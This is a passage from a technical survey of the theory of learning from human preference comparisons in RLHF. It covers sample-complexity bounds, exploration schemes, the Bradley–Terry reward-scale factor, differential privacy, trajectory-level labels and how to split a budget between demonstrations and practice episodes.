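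Accurate weights in those directions don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four replies where choosing the reply with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large n is. This can happen when a reply appears in only one comparison and happens to win. The likelihood keeps rising as that reply's estimated reward rises, so the estimate goes as high as the permitted range allows. The learner then picks that reply, and more comparisons among the other replies don't correct the mistake.

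Pessimism prevents this, as it did with recorded rewards. The method of Zhu and colleagues keeps every set of weights that fits the votes reasonably well, values each policy under the least favourable set and picks the policy with the highest value. Its loss is at most of order Λ√(d/n), where Λ is large if the best policy's replies have features that the compared pairs rarely vary. They also prove a lower bound of the same order. An error of ε therefore takes on the order of

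Λ²d/ε²

comparisons, and this slow rate is tight as long as the range of rewards is fixed.

Votes give information only about differences between replies, and the definition of Λ has to allow for this. Suppose two replies have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them teaches the learner about the second weight and nothing about the first. Λ is infinite if the first reply's features are measured from zero, because the reply then looks completely uncovered. Measuring them from the other reply's features instead gives excellent coverage and a Λ of at most 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector from all features, and suggest the most common feature vector in the data as a good choice.

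Annotators can also rank several replies at once. The developers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, split each ranking into all its pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but that fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives estimates with lower variance in large samples.

### Two rounds of labelling with a penalty

With a KL penalty, comparisons allow the fast rate. *Sharp Analysis*, by Zhao and colleagues, obtains it with two rounds of data collection. In the first round, annotators compare replies drawn from the reference policy. The learner fits a reward to these comparisons and computes the best penalised policy for it. In the second round, annotators compare replies drawn from this policy. The learner then fits a new reward to the comparisons from both rounds and returns the best penalised policy for that reward.

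The first round only has to bring the reward error below about β for every reply. Errors of that size change the penalised policy's probabilities by at most a constant factor, so the intermediate policy produces each reply about as often as the best policy does. The second round's comparisons therefore cover the best policy's replies well, and the loss falls as 1/(βn).

Let N be the number of candidate reward functions. For a fixed reward range, the total is of order

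( D²/β² + 1/(βε) ) · log N

comparisons. D² is a coverage coefficient. It compares the largest squared error that two candidates can have on any one reply with their average squared error on the reference policy's replies, after removing the constant that votes can't reveal. With d linear features and a well-chosen reference policy, D² is of order d.

The lower bound is of order log N/(ε · max{ε, β}), for ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4. It has no coverage term, so the bounds match only when ε is below about β/D². With D² = 20 and β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.005. At ε = 0.001, the coverage term adds 2,000 · log N comparisons to the second term's 10,000 · log N. At ε = 0.01, it makes up two thirds of the total.

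Some problems don't need a coverage term of that size. Suppose there are S equally common prompts, each with two replies that the reference policy chooses equally often, and the reward gap at each prompt is unrelated to the others. Then D² = S and log N is roughly proportional to S, so the coverage term is about S²/β². But the bound for recorded rewards, SAC/(βε), is of order S/(βε) here, because A and C are both at most 2. Since a comparison of close replies is about as informative as a rating, that rate probably holds for comparisons too.

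In other problems, poor coverage unavoidably increases the number of samples needed. If the reference policy gives a good reply once in 10,000 attempts, a learner that can only sample replies from its own policies has to keep sampling until one appears. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 proofs that any learner starting from the reference policy needs roughly C samples in the worst case, where C is the coverage coefficient. The second round helps because C is then added to 1/(βε) instead of multiplying it.

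### When one reply almost always wins

All these rates treat the range of rewards as a constant, which hides a very large factor. The Bradley–Terry model ties the scale of the reward to how often people disagree, so dividing every reward by ten would change the predicted votes, whereas in earlier problems it only changed the units. With a reward gap Δ of 10, the worse reply wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Because the outcome is nearly certain, the learner gets almost no information from it about the exact size of the gap. The variance of the gap estimated from n comparisons is (e^Δ + 2 + e^(−Δ))/n, which at Δ = 10 is about 5,500 times its value for equal replies.

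| Largest gap R | Worse reply wins | e^R + 2 + e^(−R) | Its square | R⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5.1 | 26 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 22 | 490 | 2,187 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 150 | 22,600 | 78,125 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 485 million | 10 million |

The full upper bound of Zhao and colleagues contains a factor of e^R, and that of Zhu and colleagues contains the square in the fourth column. The square arises because the proof divides the largest possible noise in the votes by the smallest possible curvature of the likelihood, even though the noise is also small where the curvature is small. The large-sample variance contains the factor only once, so the square is probably a weakness of the proof. Neither paper's lower bound contains the factor.

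The number of comparisons a learner needs depends on which pairs the annotators see. Suppose three replies have rewards of 0, 8 and 10. If annotators compare each of the two good replies only with the poor one, both win almost every time. Picking the better of the two with 95 per cent confidence then takes about 11,000 comparisons for each good reply, whereas three comparisons are enough if annotators compare the good replies with each other.

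Better analysis can't remove the need for many comparisons when the dataset is fixed and its pairs are lopsided. By the coin argument, deciding whether a reply's reward is 8 or 10 by comparing it with a reply worth 0 takes at least about 8,100 comparisons at a 5 per cent error rate. A learner that chooses its own pairs may need far fewer.

### Choosing more even contests

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the first online guarantee that is polynomial in the range. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, trains a policy in stages. In each stage, the policy learns to win as often as possible against a fixed opponent policy, with one reply in every pair coming from each. The trained policy then becomes the opponent for the next stage.

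While the opponent is much worse than the best policy, winning more often raises the reward by at least a constant amount per stage. After about R stages, the opponent is good enough that further contests are fairly even. Chen and colleagues prove that when a reply's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. The exponential factor then disappears, and the total is of order

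d · R⁷ · log N/ε²

comparisons.

At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, which is smaller than the squared factor in the table but far larger than a single factor of e^R. It falls below e^R only when R is above about 21. The theorem also assumes that the probability of each vote is linear in d known features. It measures loss in reward alone, with β shrinking towards zero, so it gives up the fast rate. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also avoids the exponential by optimising win rates.

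With an 8-billion-parameter language model, SE-POPO won 73.3 per cent of its contests on held-out prompts after three rounds, against 72.4 per cent for DPO without deliberate exploration. A separate test supports the explanation based on lopsided pairs. DPO's win rate against the starting model reached 91.2 per cent when both replies in each pair came from the latest model, and 89.4 per cent when one reply always came from the starting model. These gains are much smaller than the difference between the guarantees, so either the exponential factor rarely appears in full or three rounds are too few to show it.

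*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that some earlier exploration methods can take exponentially long. One such method draws both replies from an optimistic policy. In the paper's example, one reply has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. The algorithm keeps trying the two poor replies because its estimates of how they compare with the good one are uncertain, but it compares them with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 0.16, it loses at least 1/2 per round for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds when β = 0.1 and R = 1. Other methods compare an optimistic reply with one from the reference policy, and these can fail when the reference reply is so poor that it always loses.

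Li and Yan's own algorithm compares replies from two successive policies, so the policy it compares against improves as the learner does. For a single prompt, the algorithm's regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) over T rounds. Reducing the average loss to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε^(2+β) comparisons, which is slightly worse than the slow rate at β = 0.1 and cubic in 1/ε at β = 1. The other factors are polynomial in the number of replies and the reward range, apart from terms that depend on how well the reference policy agrees with people. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential must slow the rate in T, but they leave the best exponent open.

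### A case where no choice of pairs helps

A short calculation suggests that the penalised problem does need a factor of e^R in its worst case. Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, one with a reward about 10 higher than the other. Suppose also that β = 1 and the reference policy chooses the better reply once in 22,000 attempts. The penalty and the reward then balance, so the best penalised policy chooses each reply about half the time. An error of x in the estimated gap lowers the penalised objective by about x²/(8β), as it did for two equal replies. But every comparison must be between these two replies, and the better one almost always wins, so each comparison gives little information about the size of the gap.

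Reducing the loss to 0.01 takes about 275,000 comparisons here, compared with 50 if the replies had equal rewards and equal reference probabilities. The general requirement is of order e^R/(βε), even if the learner can choose which pairs to compare. Adding nine more replies, with rewards 1 to 9 above the worst, would reduce the 275,000 comparisons to about 6,400, because the learner could add up ten small reward gaps.

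This is consistent with the polynomial bounds. Chen and colleagues measure reward alone, so their learner would choose the better reply. Li and Yan's bound contains a factor of κ^β, where κ is the largest ratio by which the reference policy may favour a reply that people like much less. In this example κ is e^(R/β), so κ^β is again e^R.

The exponential factor disappears when the reference policy is more sensible. If it chose each reply half the time, the best policy with β = 0.1 would almost never choose a reply that is worse by 10, so the learner could misjudge that gap badly and lose almost nothing. The factor therefore matters mainly when a developer wants to stay close to a reference policy that strongly favours replies people almost never prefer.

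### Greedy sampling and the strength of the penalty

Optimism and pessimism both require the learner to calculate how uncertain it is, which is hard for a large neural network. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fast rate is possible without either. The learner fits a reward, uses the policy that maximises that reward minus the penalty, and repeats. In the online setting, it compares each reply from this policy with one from the reference policy.

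This works because the penalty itself forces some exploration. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy for any reward function gives each reply between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. No reply that the reference policy can produce ever disappears. For recorded comparisons, Wu and colleagues prove that order

C · log N · e^(2/β)/(βε)

comparisons are enough, where C measures how well the data cover pairs drawn from the reference policy.

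This exponential factor has a different source from the exponential in the reward range. Rewards differ by at most 1 here, so the votes are always reasonably informative. The factor comes from converting errors under the reference policy into errors under a policy whose probabilities may differ by a factor of e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the factor e^(2/β) is 485 million. Li and Yan report that InstructGPT worked best with β of about 0.01 to 0.02, and at 0.02 the factor has 44 digits.

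In simulations by Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than optimistic methods. But the simulations used β = 1, where e^(2/β) is 7.4, so they don't show what happens under a weak penalty. Ji and colleagues list the online version of this bound among those with no matching lower bound, which leaves open whether greedy sampling's regret actually includes the exponential factor.

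Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward can describe, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The target is then a policy that no opponent can beat on average, after penalties. They prove the first 1/ε rate for these problems, with an even larger exponential factor.

### What fresh comparisons change

Many developers now collect comparisons in several rounds, each time using replies from the latest model. Kim and colleagues prove that this can help even without deliberate exploration. They study DPO with bounded rewards and policies that reweight the reference policy according to d known features.

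If all the replies come from the reference policy, poor coverage raises the number of comparisons needed for every further gain in accuracy. For small errors, the KL divergence from the best policy after n comparisons is at least of order C/n in the worst case. If each new batch instead uses replies from the updated policy, the first batch needs about C comparisons to bring the policy closer to the target. The updated policy produces more relevant replies, so the next batch of the same size is more informative. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until ordinary sampling error dominates.

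The regularised loss is β times the divergence, so the results can be converted as follows. The example uses β = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and C = 10,000, and omits constants and factors that depend on d.

| Source of replies | Comparisons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy only | at least βC/ε | 1,000,000 |
| Latest policy in each round | at most the larger of 1/(βε) and C · log(1/(βε))/2 | 46,000 |

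Coverage again enters the bound as an added term instead of a multiplier, as in the two-round scheme of Zhao and colleagues. For this analysis, a gap of order d remains between the upper and lower bounds. The guarantee also contains an exponential in the reward range, which is a constant because rewards are assumed to be bounded.

Choosing the replies carefully can remove C. Kim and colleagues' second algorithm draws half its data from a distribution computed before training so that the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space. Two rounds and order d/(βε) comparisons are then enough when ε is small. However, annotators have to compare replies that the reference policy might almost never produce, and the design requires a separate calculation for every prompt.

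### Clear winners are easy to find

The worst-case rates assume the reward gaps that make learning hardest for each ε. When the gaps are fixed and there is no penalty, the learner only has to identify the best reply to each prompt, and its chance of error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. For two replies with a gap of 1, a majority vote over n comparisons errs with probability at most e^(−0.12n), so 58 comparisons are enough to reduce the expected loss to 0.001. With a gap of 0.1, reaching the same loss takes up to about 3,700 comparisons.

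*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) extends this to linear rewards and recorded data. The loss of its algorithm, RL-LOW, falls at least as fast as e^(−cn/h), where c is a constant and h depends on the reward gap of each suboptimal reply. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound with the same exponent up to a constant factor, so h correctly measures how hard each problem is.

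A KL penalty rules out this exponential improvement. The best penalised policy depends on the exact size of each gap, not just on which reply is better, so the loss falls only as 1/n.

### The price of private votes

Annotators may not want to reveal their true votes even to the developer. Under randomised response, each annotator's device reports the true vote with probability e^α/(1 + e^α) and the opposite vote otherwise, where a smaller α gives more privacy. With α = 1, 27 per cent of the reported votes are false.

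The false votes shrink the visible difference between two replies to (e^α − 1)/(e^α + 1) times its true size, and the number of comparisons needed grows as the inverse square of that factor. The 5,000 comparisons needed earlier for an error of 0.001 become about 23,000 at α = 1 and 2 million at α = 0.1. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) proves that this increase is unavoidable for recorded comparisons. With a KL penalty, the loss is of order 1/((e^α − 1)²n), with a matching lower bound, so it still falls at the fast rate of 1/n. The formula is useful only for strong privacy (small α), since for large α it would fall below the loss with fully public votes.

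Privacy requires far fewer extra comparisons if annotators trust the developer with their votes and the votes only have to be unrecoverable from the trained model. The developer can then add noise once to a total instead of to every vote. The added noise in an average shrinks as 1/n, while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n, so with enough data the added noise becomes negligible. Chen and Tan prove a version of this for RL-LOW, whose difficulty measure h stays the same as n grows.

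Protecting the vote alone may not be enough, because a prompt can describe someone's illness or job. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the whole record, including the prompt and both replies, by adding noise only while fitting the reward. Any policy computed from that reward is then private without further noise. Privacy adds a separate term to the usual error, and the paper's lower bound matches its upper bound up to logarithmic factors for some combinations of sample size and privacy level.

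## What is known for the whole pipeline?

When annotators compare two whole conversations, a single vote covers a dozen replies, and the learner has to work out which of them mattered. It may also have to learn how customers respond. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that a learner that can explore still needs no more episodes with comparisons than with rewards, as long as people's choices follow a known model.

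### Running an ordinary algorithm on votes

Wang and colleagues put an interface between a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and the annotators. The interface keeps every reward function that fits the annotators' comparisons so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on the difference in reward between that trajectory and one fixed trajectory. If they do, the interface returns that difference without asking the annotators. Otherwise, annotators compare the two trajectories many times, and the interface discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

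The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is, and not on how many episodes the algorithm plays. In a finite MDP where annotators compare single state-action pairs, the method needs order

H³SA/ε² episodes and ζ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons.

Here ζ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link function, which converts a reward gap into the probability of being preferred. In the Bradley–Terry model with gaps up to R, ζ is e^R + 2 + e^(−R), the same factor as in the section on one-step choices.

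The number of episodes matches the benchmark for observed rewards, but the number of comparisons is large. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm uses 4,000,000ζ² comparisons and 500,000 episodes. Fewer comparisons are enough for a finite table of state-action pairs. The first time the algorithm reaches a pair, annotators could compare it with one fixed pair about ζ²H²/ε² times, and the learner could store the result. This takes ζ²H²SA/ε² comparisons in total, or 100,000ζ² in the example. The interface uses more comparisons because its analysis also covers reward functions that generalise from one pair to another.

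The reduction requires an algorithm that tolerates small errors in the rewards, as most do. Tabular methods, for example, tolerate errors of order ε/H on each step. The reduction also requires a link function that is known and never flat. Wang and colleagues prove that if the link function is unknown or flat somewhere, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited votes.

The second condition rules out annotators who never make a mistake, because occasional disagreement between annotators is needed to learn how large the gaps between outcomes are. Suppose they always prefer six working turns to the outcome of a cautious policy, and always prefer that outcome to no working turns. Their votes would be the same whether the policy always produces five working turns, which is better than an even gamble between six and none, or always produces one, which is worse.

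### Which trajectories to compare

When people judge whole trajectories, reward gaps can be as large as the task length H, so ζ grows exponentially with H. It is about 150 for H = 5, compared with about 5 for single steps. The learner also has to choose which trajectories to show them.

Saha, Pacchiano and Lee's *Dueling RL* (2021) describes each trajectory by d features and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them. The regret bound sums the learner's remaining uncertainty in each round about the difference between the two policies it plays, and adds a term for unknown transitions. This gives regret of order ζd√T over T rounds, which corresponds to ζ²d²/ε² comparisons for an average error of ε. However, algorithms of this type have to find the pair of policies whose difference is most uncertain, which is computationally intractable even in finite MDPs.

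*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces the search with random noise. In each round, the learner fits a reward to the votes, adds noise that is larger in poorly explored directions, and trains a policy on the noisy reward with any standard algorithm. Annotators then compare a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. The noise makes the learner optimistic in a constant fraction of rounds, which is enough to guarantee exploration.

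The table compares the rates, omitting constants, logarithms and separate factors of the horizon. The last column gives the coefficient of 1/ε² when d = 40 and ζ = 150.

| Method | Comparisons | Multiplier of 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic search, from the regret of *Dueling RL* | ζ²d²/ε² | 36 million |
| Interface of Wang and colleagues | ζ²d³/ε² | 1.4 billion |
| Random noise, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | ζd³/ε² | 9.6 million |

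Using random noise instead of optimism adds a factor of d, but the newer analysis removes a factor of ζ, so its rate is the lowest whenever d is smaller than ζ.

A second version of the algorithm collects trajectories in large batches, so annotators can work in parallel instead of one round at a time, and it asks for votes only on the most informative pairs. In a simulated pole-balancing task with artificial votes, it performed about as well as training on the true reward and used far fewer comparisons than the first version. This saving isn't guaranteed. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that achieving regret of order √T requires order T comparisons in the worst case.

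### Recorded comparisons can hide the best policy

With a fixed dataset, comparisons can be much harder to learn from than rewards. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues beyond linear rewards. It needs at most order

C_traj · ζ² · log N/ε²

comparisons when the transitions are known, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. C_traj is the largest ratio between how often the target policy and the data produce the same whole trajectory. A lower bound of order (C_traj − 1)/ε² shows that the dependence on C_traj and ε is right.

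Ordinary offline learning only requires a bound on C, the coverage coefficient for single state-action pairs. C_traj can be as large as C^H, so C = 2 can mean C_traj = 64 for a six-turn conversation. Zhan and colleagues prove that a bound on C isn't enough when learning from comparisons. For C of 2 or more, some problems have a constant loss that remains however many comparisons are collected, even when the reward is a sum over steps.

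A two-turn task shows how this can happen. On each turn the worker either follows a script or improvises, and the state never changes. In one world each scripted reply earns 1 and each improvised reply earns 0, and in the other world the rewards are swapped. In half of the recorded conversations the worker follows the script and then improvises, and in the other half the worker does the opposite. Every recorded conversation has a total reward of 1 in both worlds, so the votes are fair coin flips and a learner can't use them to tell which world it is in. Yet the right reply appears in half the records on each turn, so C is only 2. The best policy earns 2, while any learner averages 1 over the two worlds. If the records included the reward for each turn, one conversation would be enough to identify the world.

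*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another algorithm that matches the upper bound on comparisons and again relies on trajectory coverage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) instead obtains a guarantee that depends only on C, but it assumes that both trajectories in each pair come from one policy whose choices depend only on the current state. A single worker who chose at random on each turn would produce two scripted replies in a quarter of the conversations, and comparing those with the rest would settle the question. Mixing the logs of two consistent workers breaks the assumption, although each worker satisfies it alone. This difference in assumptions probably explains the apparent conflict between the two results, and it matters in practice because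 preference datasets often combine the output of several models.

Zhan and colleagues also consider votes on single actions, where annotators judge each action by what would follow if the learner then played perfectly. The data then only need to cover single steps, and ζ depends on how much one action can change the total. If the change is at most 1, ζ is about 5, compared with 405 for a six-turn conversation. The guarantee requires near-ties between actions to be rare and assumes that annotators can foresee the best continuation.

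### The cost of one label per trajectory

Ren and Xie first measure how much more data is needed when each recorded trajectory has a single numerical score instead of a reward for each step. The score only has to equal the total reward on average. Learning from these scores takes on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories, and a lower bound of order H⁴/ε² holds even when C is at most 2. With a reward for each step, the lower bound is of order H³/ε².

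The hard problem has one state per step and two actions, so there is nothing to learn about transitions. Suppose the score is as noisy as a coin flip between 0 and H. To compare the two actions at one step, the learner averages the scores of the trajectories that contain each action, which leaves an error of about H/√n after n trajectories. The learner cannot detect a difference between the actions smaller than this error. Differences of this size at all H steps add up to a total loss of about H²/√n.

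For comparisons, Ren and Xie prove an upper bound of the same H⁴C/ε², multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model. They don't prove a lower bound, but the same chain of choices suggests one. If all the gaps are tiny, the totals are close and each vote behaves like a rating with constant noise. The learner can then estimate each gap only to within about 1/√n, so it loses about H/√n in total and needs order H²/ε² comparisons. The correct power of H is therefore still uncertain, even setting ζ aside.

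A single label is nearly useless for some goals. For example, a trajectory may succeed only if every step does, as in a proof, where one error invalidates the whole. Ren and Xie show that the number of trajectories needed can then grow as 2^H, even with C = 2 and no randomness in the environment. Bringing the expected loss below 1/8 takes at least about 260,000 trajectories for 20 steps and 270 million for 30. The recorded policy in this example gets each step right only half the time, so it almost never succeeds. A policy that got each step right 95 per cent of the time would get all 20 steps right in 36 per cent of its attempts, and the learner could study those.

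### When the votes don't follow a reward

When preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), Wang and colleagues aim for the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other. If the votes depend only on how each episode ends, two copies of a learning algorithm can find this policy by playing against each other. Each vote gives a reward of 1 to one copy and 0 to the other. The algorithm must work even when rewards change from episode to episode. If its regret after T episodes is at most B√T, then 16B²/ε² episodes are enough.

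In a random environment, this target can differ from the highest average reward even when a reward exists. Suppose one assistant always produces four working turns, and another produces six in 60 per cent of conversations and none in the rest. The second averages 3.6 turns, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins 54 per cent of comparisons with the first, because a vote doesn't fully reflect how much worse the losing conversation was. Developers who train directly on win rates therefore have to decide whether they want reliable performance or frequent wins.

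### The pipeline theorem

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* analyses all the stages together. The learner fits the add-one clone to N demonstrations. The clone then plays pairs of episodes, annotators compare the two episodes in each pair, and the learner fits a reward to their votes by maximum likelihood. It then practises without observing any rewards, using UCBVI-Ent+ to maximise the fitted reward minus a penalty for deviating from the clone's policy. This procedure is a simplified version of how developers train language models.

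Assume that the expert is within ε/15 of the best policy. The theorem then promises a policy within ε of the best, with high probability, given order

- ζSA/ε comparisons,
- H²SA/ε demonstrations,
- H⁶S³A²/(Nε²) practice episodes.

The last number is the same as when the learner observes rewards during practice. In a linear MDP with d features, d replaces SA in the first two conditions, and the number of episodes becomes H⁶d³/(Nε²).

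The published proof gives a requirement that scales with ζ² rather than ζ, because it relies on an error bound for the fitted reward that contains ζ². For totals of up to 5 and the values of S, A and ε used above, this raises the requirement from 60,000 comparisons to 9 million. As in the one-step bounds, the square is probably a weakness of the proof. Measuring errors in the predicted votes by Hellinger distance throughout seems to reduce ζ² to ζ, because that distance gives more weight to errors in near-certain outcomes. The improved bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues for linear rewards has the same reduction.

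### How errors pass from stage to stage

Let f be the error in the fitted reward of a trajectory. The learner can fall short of the expert for two reasons. It may do worse on the fitted reward, by at most the solver's error plus β · KL(expert ‖ clone), as in the previous section. The fitted reward may also overrate the learner's trajectories relative to the expert's, by the difference between the averages of f under the two policies, so an error that is the same for every trajectory cancels.

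The votes provide no direct evidence about f under either policy, because the clone produced every trajectory that the annotators saw. They only ensure that f varies little among the clone's own trajectories. To extend this to another policy π, the proof shows that the average of f changes between the clone and π by at most

√(2VD) + HD/3,

where V is the variance of f under the clone and D is the divergence of π from the clone. With H = 5, V = 0.04 and D = 0.05, the change is at most 0.15.

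For the expert, cloning makes D small. For the learner, the penalty has to do so, and here the argument becomes circular. Errors in the fitted reward can make it seem worthwhile to move away from the clone, and moving away increases the effect of those errors. If β is at least H, however, each turn of this circle multiplies the effect by at most two thirds, so it stays bounded. The total loss is then at most

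3 · (expert's loss + solver's error) + 9V/H + (β + 4H) · KL(expert ‖ clone).

After n comparisons, V is of order ζHSA/n, so ζSA/ε comparisons are enough to keep the second term below ε. After N demonstrations, the divergence is of order SAH/N, so H²SA/ε demonstrations are enough to keep the part with 4H below ε. Both sample sizes grow only as 1/ε because V and the divergence no longer appear under a square root.

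Pessimism is unnecessary because the learner stays too close to the clone to exploit a badly estimated reward. In a deterministic environment, the penalty lets any trajectory's probability grow by a factor of at most e^(H/β), as noted earlier, and this factor is at most e here because β is at least H. Suppose the clone produces a particular conversation containing dangerous advice once in a thousand times, and the fitted reward wrongly ranks that conversation first. The learner then produces it at most about 2.7 times in a thousand. Pessimism would require searching over all plausible rewards, which is computationally hard in general. The coverage lower bound of Zhan and colleagues doesn't apply here, because the demonstrations guarantee that the clone is close to a good policy.

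This protection limits what the last stage can achieve. In the running example with 10,000 demonstrations, β = H = 5, so training changes the relative probability of two actions by at most a factor of e. The guarantee also assumes a nearly optimal expert and includes three times the expert's loss. It therefore doesn't explain how RLHF could produce a model much better than the people who wrote its demonstrations, which is often the reason for using RLHF.

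### Auditing the three budgets

The table lists what the theorem requires at each stage and a lower bound for that stage alone. The last column uses S = 10, A = 4, H = 5, ε = 0.1 and N = 10,000, and omits constants and logarithms.

| Budget | Enough | Necessary for the stage | Gap | Enough in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | H²SA/ε | H²SA/ε | logarithms | 10,000 |
| Comparisons | ζSA/ε | SA/ε (rough) | ζ | 60,000 |
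| Practice episodes | H⁶S³A²/(Nε²) | H⁴S²A²/(Nε²) (rough) | H²S | 2.5 million |

The first lower bound follows from the result that cloning cannot reduce the KL divergence faster than SAH/N. The second comes from counting parameters. The reward has about HSA unknown values, so V cannot fall below order HSA/n, even if every contest is close. The third assumes the candidate rate H³SA/(βε) for regularised online learning, and that rate is only a sketch. If it is right, a better solver could cut practice in the example to about 10,000 episodes.

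These are requirements of one method, and another method might avoid them. No published lower bound appears to cover all three budgets together. Such a bound would have to describe how much of one budget can replace another. It can't consist of a separate minimum for each budget, because the interface of Wang and colleagues needs no demonstrations, and SH²/ε demonstrations from a deterministic expert make both comparisons and practice unnecessary.

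In finite MDPs, the theorem adds little to plain cloning in the range it covers. It requires at least H²SA/ε demonstrations, and a plain clone's average loss is of order SH²/N up to a logarithm, even for a stochastic expert. At N = 10,000 that is 0.025, a quarter of the target. The expert's own loss adds up to ε/15, so by Markov's inequality the clone misses the target at most about a third of the time, even without comparisons. Comparisons and practice then mainly make success more certain. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* notes that imitation alone is enough with this many demonstrations if the expert is deterministic or optimal.

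The theorem is more informative for linear MDPs, where no similar average guarantee for stochastic experts is known. A trade-off between the budgets would be more useful when there are too few demonstrations for imitation alone to succeed, but the theorem doesn't apply there because β would be smaller than H and the circular argument would fail.

### Prompts as a separate budget

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) give what they call an end-to-end analysis in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, but n in their bound is the number of training prompts. They assume that the true reward of every reply is available and is linear in d features. The learner maximises reward minus a KL penalty over the n prompts. If these prompts cover the feature space well enough, the resulting policy's loss on new prompts is of order 1/√n.

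The analysis also covers the error from the training algorithm. Gradient ascent for T steps adds an error of order T^(−1/4), and the stochastic version adds one of order T^(−1/8). Under these bounds, halving the optimisation error takes 16 times as many steps with gradient ascent and 256 times as many with the stochastic version.

For a policy trained to the exact optimum, a rate of 1/√n in the number of training prompts n is probably too pessimistic. Such a policy gives every reply to a training prompt the same probability as the best policy does. It also does so on a new prompt if the feature differences between that prompt's replies are linear combinations of differences seen in training. With d features, at most d of n + 1 random prompts can have a difference that is not a linear combination of those from the other prompts. The new prompt is therefore one of them with probability at most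 d/(n + 1), and the expected loss falls as d/n if the loss on any one prompt is bounded. With 100 features and 100,000 training prompts, at most 0.1 per cent of new prompts would have such a difference, while 1/√n is 0.3 per cent.

Li and colleagues prove a stronger result for when the average variation of the features extends in all directions under every policy in the class. In that case, above a threshold that grows roughly in proportion to d, training can reach only the true reward weights, and the loss from having too few prompts is zero.

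This analysis does not bound the number of comparisons or demonstrations, because it leaves out errors in the reward and takes the reference policy as given. It concerns a difficulty that the pipeline theorem avoids by assuming that every episode starts in the same state. Language models, by contrast, start from many different prompts, but their transitions are known, so practice episodes provide no new information about the environment. The number of episodes needed then depends on how hard the optimisation is.

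## What do the bounds imply for spending a training budget?

If a demonstration costs p and an episode costs q, a bound on samples becomes a bound on money. With N demonstrations, the penalised method of *Demonstration-Regularized RL* needs on the order of a/(Nε²) episodes, where a = H⁶S³A² in a finite MDP. The total cost is therefore

pN + qa/(Nε²).

One more demonstration adds p to the bill and saves about qa/(N²ε²) on episodes. The two amounts are equal when N = √(qa/p)/ε, and the total is then

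2√(pqa)/ε.

Halving the target error doubles this total, whereas it quadruples the cost of trial and error alone.

With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 5 again, a is 250 million. If a demonstration costs $1 and an episode costs 10 cents, then for ε = 0.01 the formula gives a plan of 500,000 demonstrations and 5 million episodes, which costs $1 million. The table compares this plan with the alternatives from earlier sections, leaving out constants and logarithms.

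| Plan | Demonstrations | Episodes | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone, by the KL guarantee | 50 million | 0 | 50 million |
| Trial and error alone | 0 | 50 million | 5 million |
| Penalised method, best split | 500,000 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Train several clones, test them and keep the best | 25,000 | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Copy a deterministic expert | 25,000 | 0 | 25,000 |

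Like the last two plans, the penalised method needs a nearly optimal expert. Its calculated cost is 20 to 40 times theirs because the formula minimises an upper bound, which may be far above the true cost.

The best split could differ too. Under the formula, the budget is split evenly between demonstrations and episodes, whatever their prices, because the bound on episodes falls as 1/N. If the number of episodes really fell as 1/N², the cheapest plan would spend two thirds of the money on demonstrations.

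### Which gaps would change the decision

A developer first has to decide whether to combine demonstrations with trial and error. Suppose the expert is deterministic and ε is 0.01. By the proved bound, combining them is cheaper than imitation alone only if a demonstration costs more than 16,000 times as much as an episode, and cheaper than trial and error alone only if a demonstration costs less than 250 times as much. The two conditions can't both hold, so a developer who trusted this bound would never combine the two methods.

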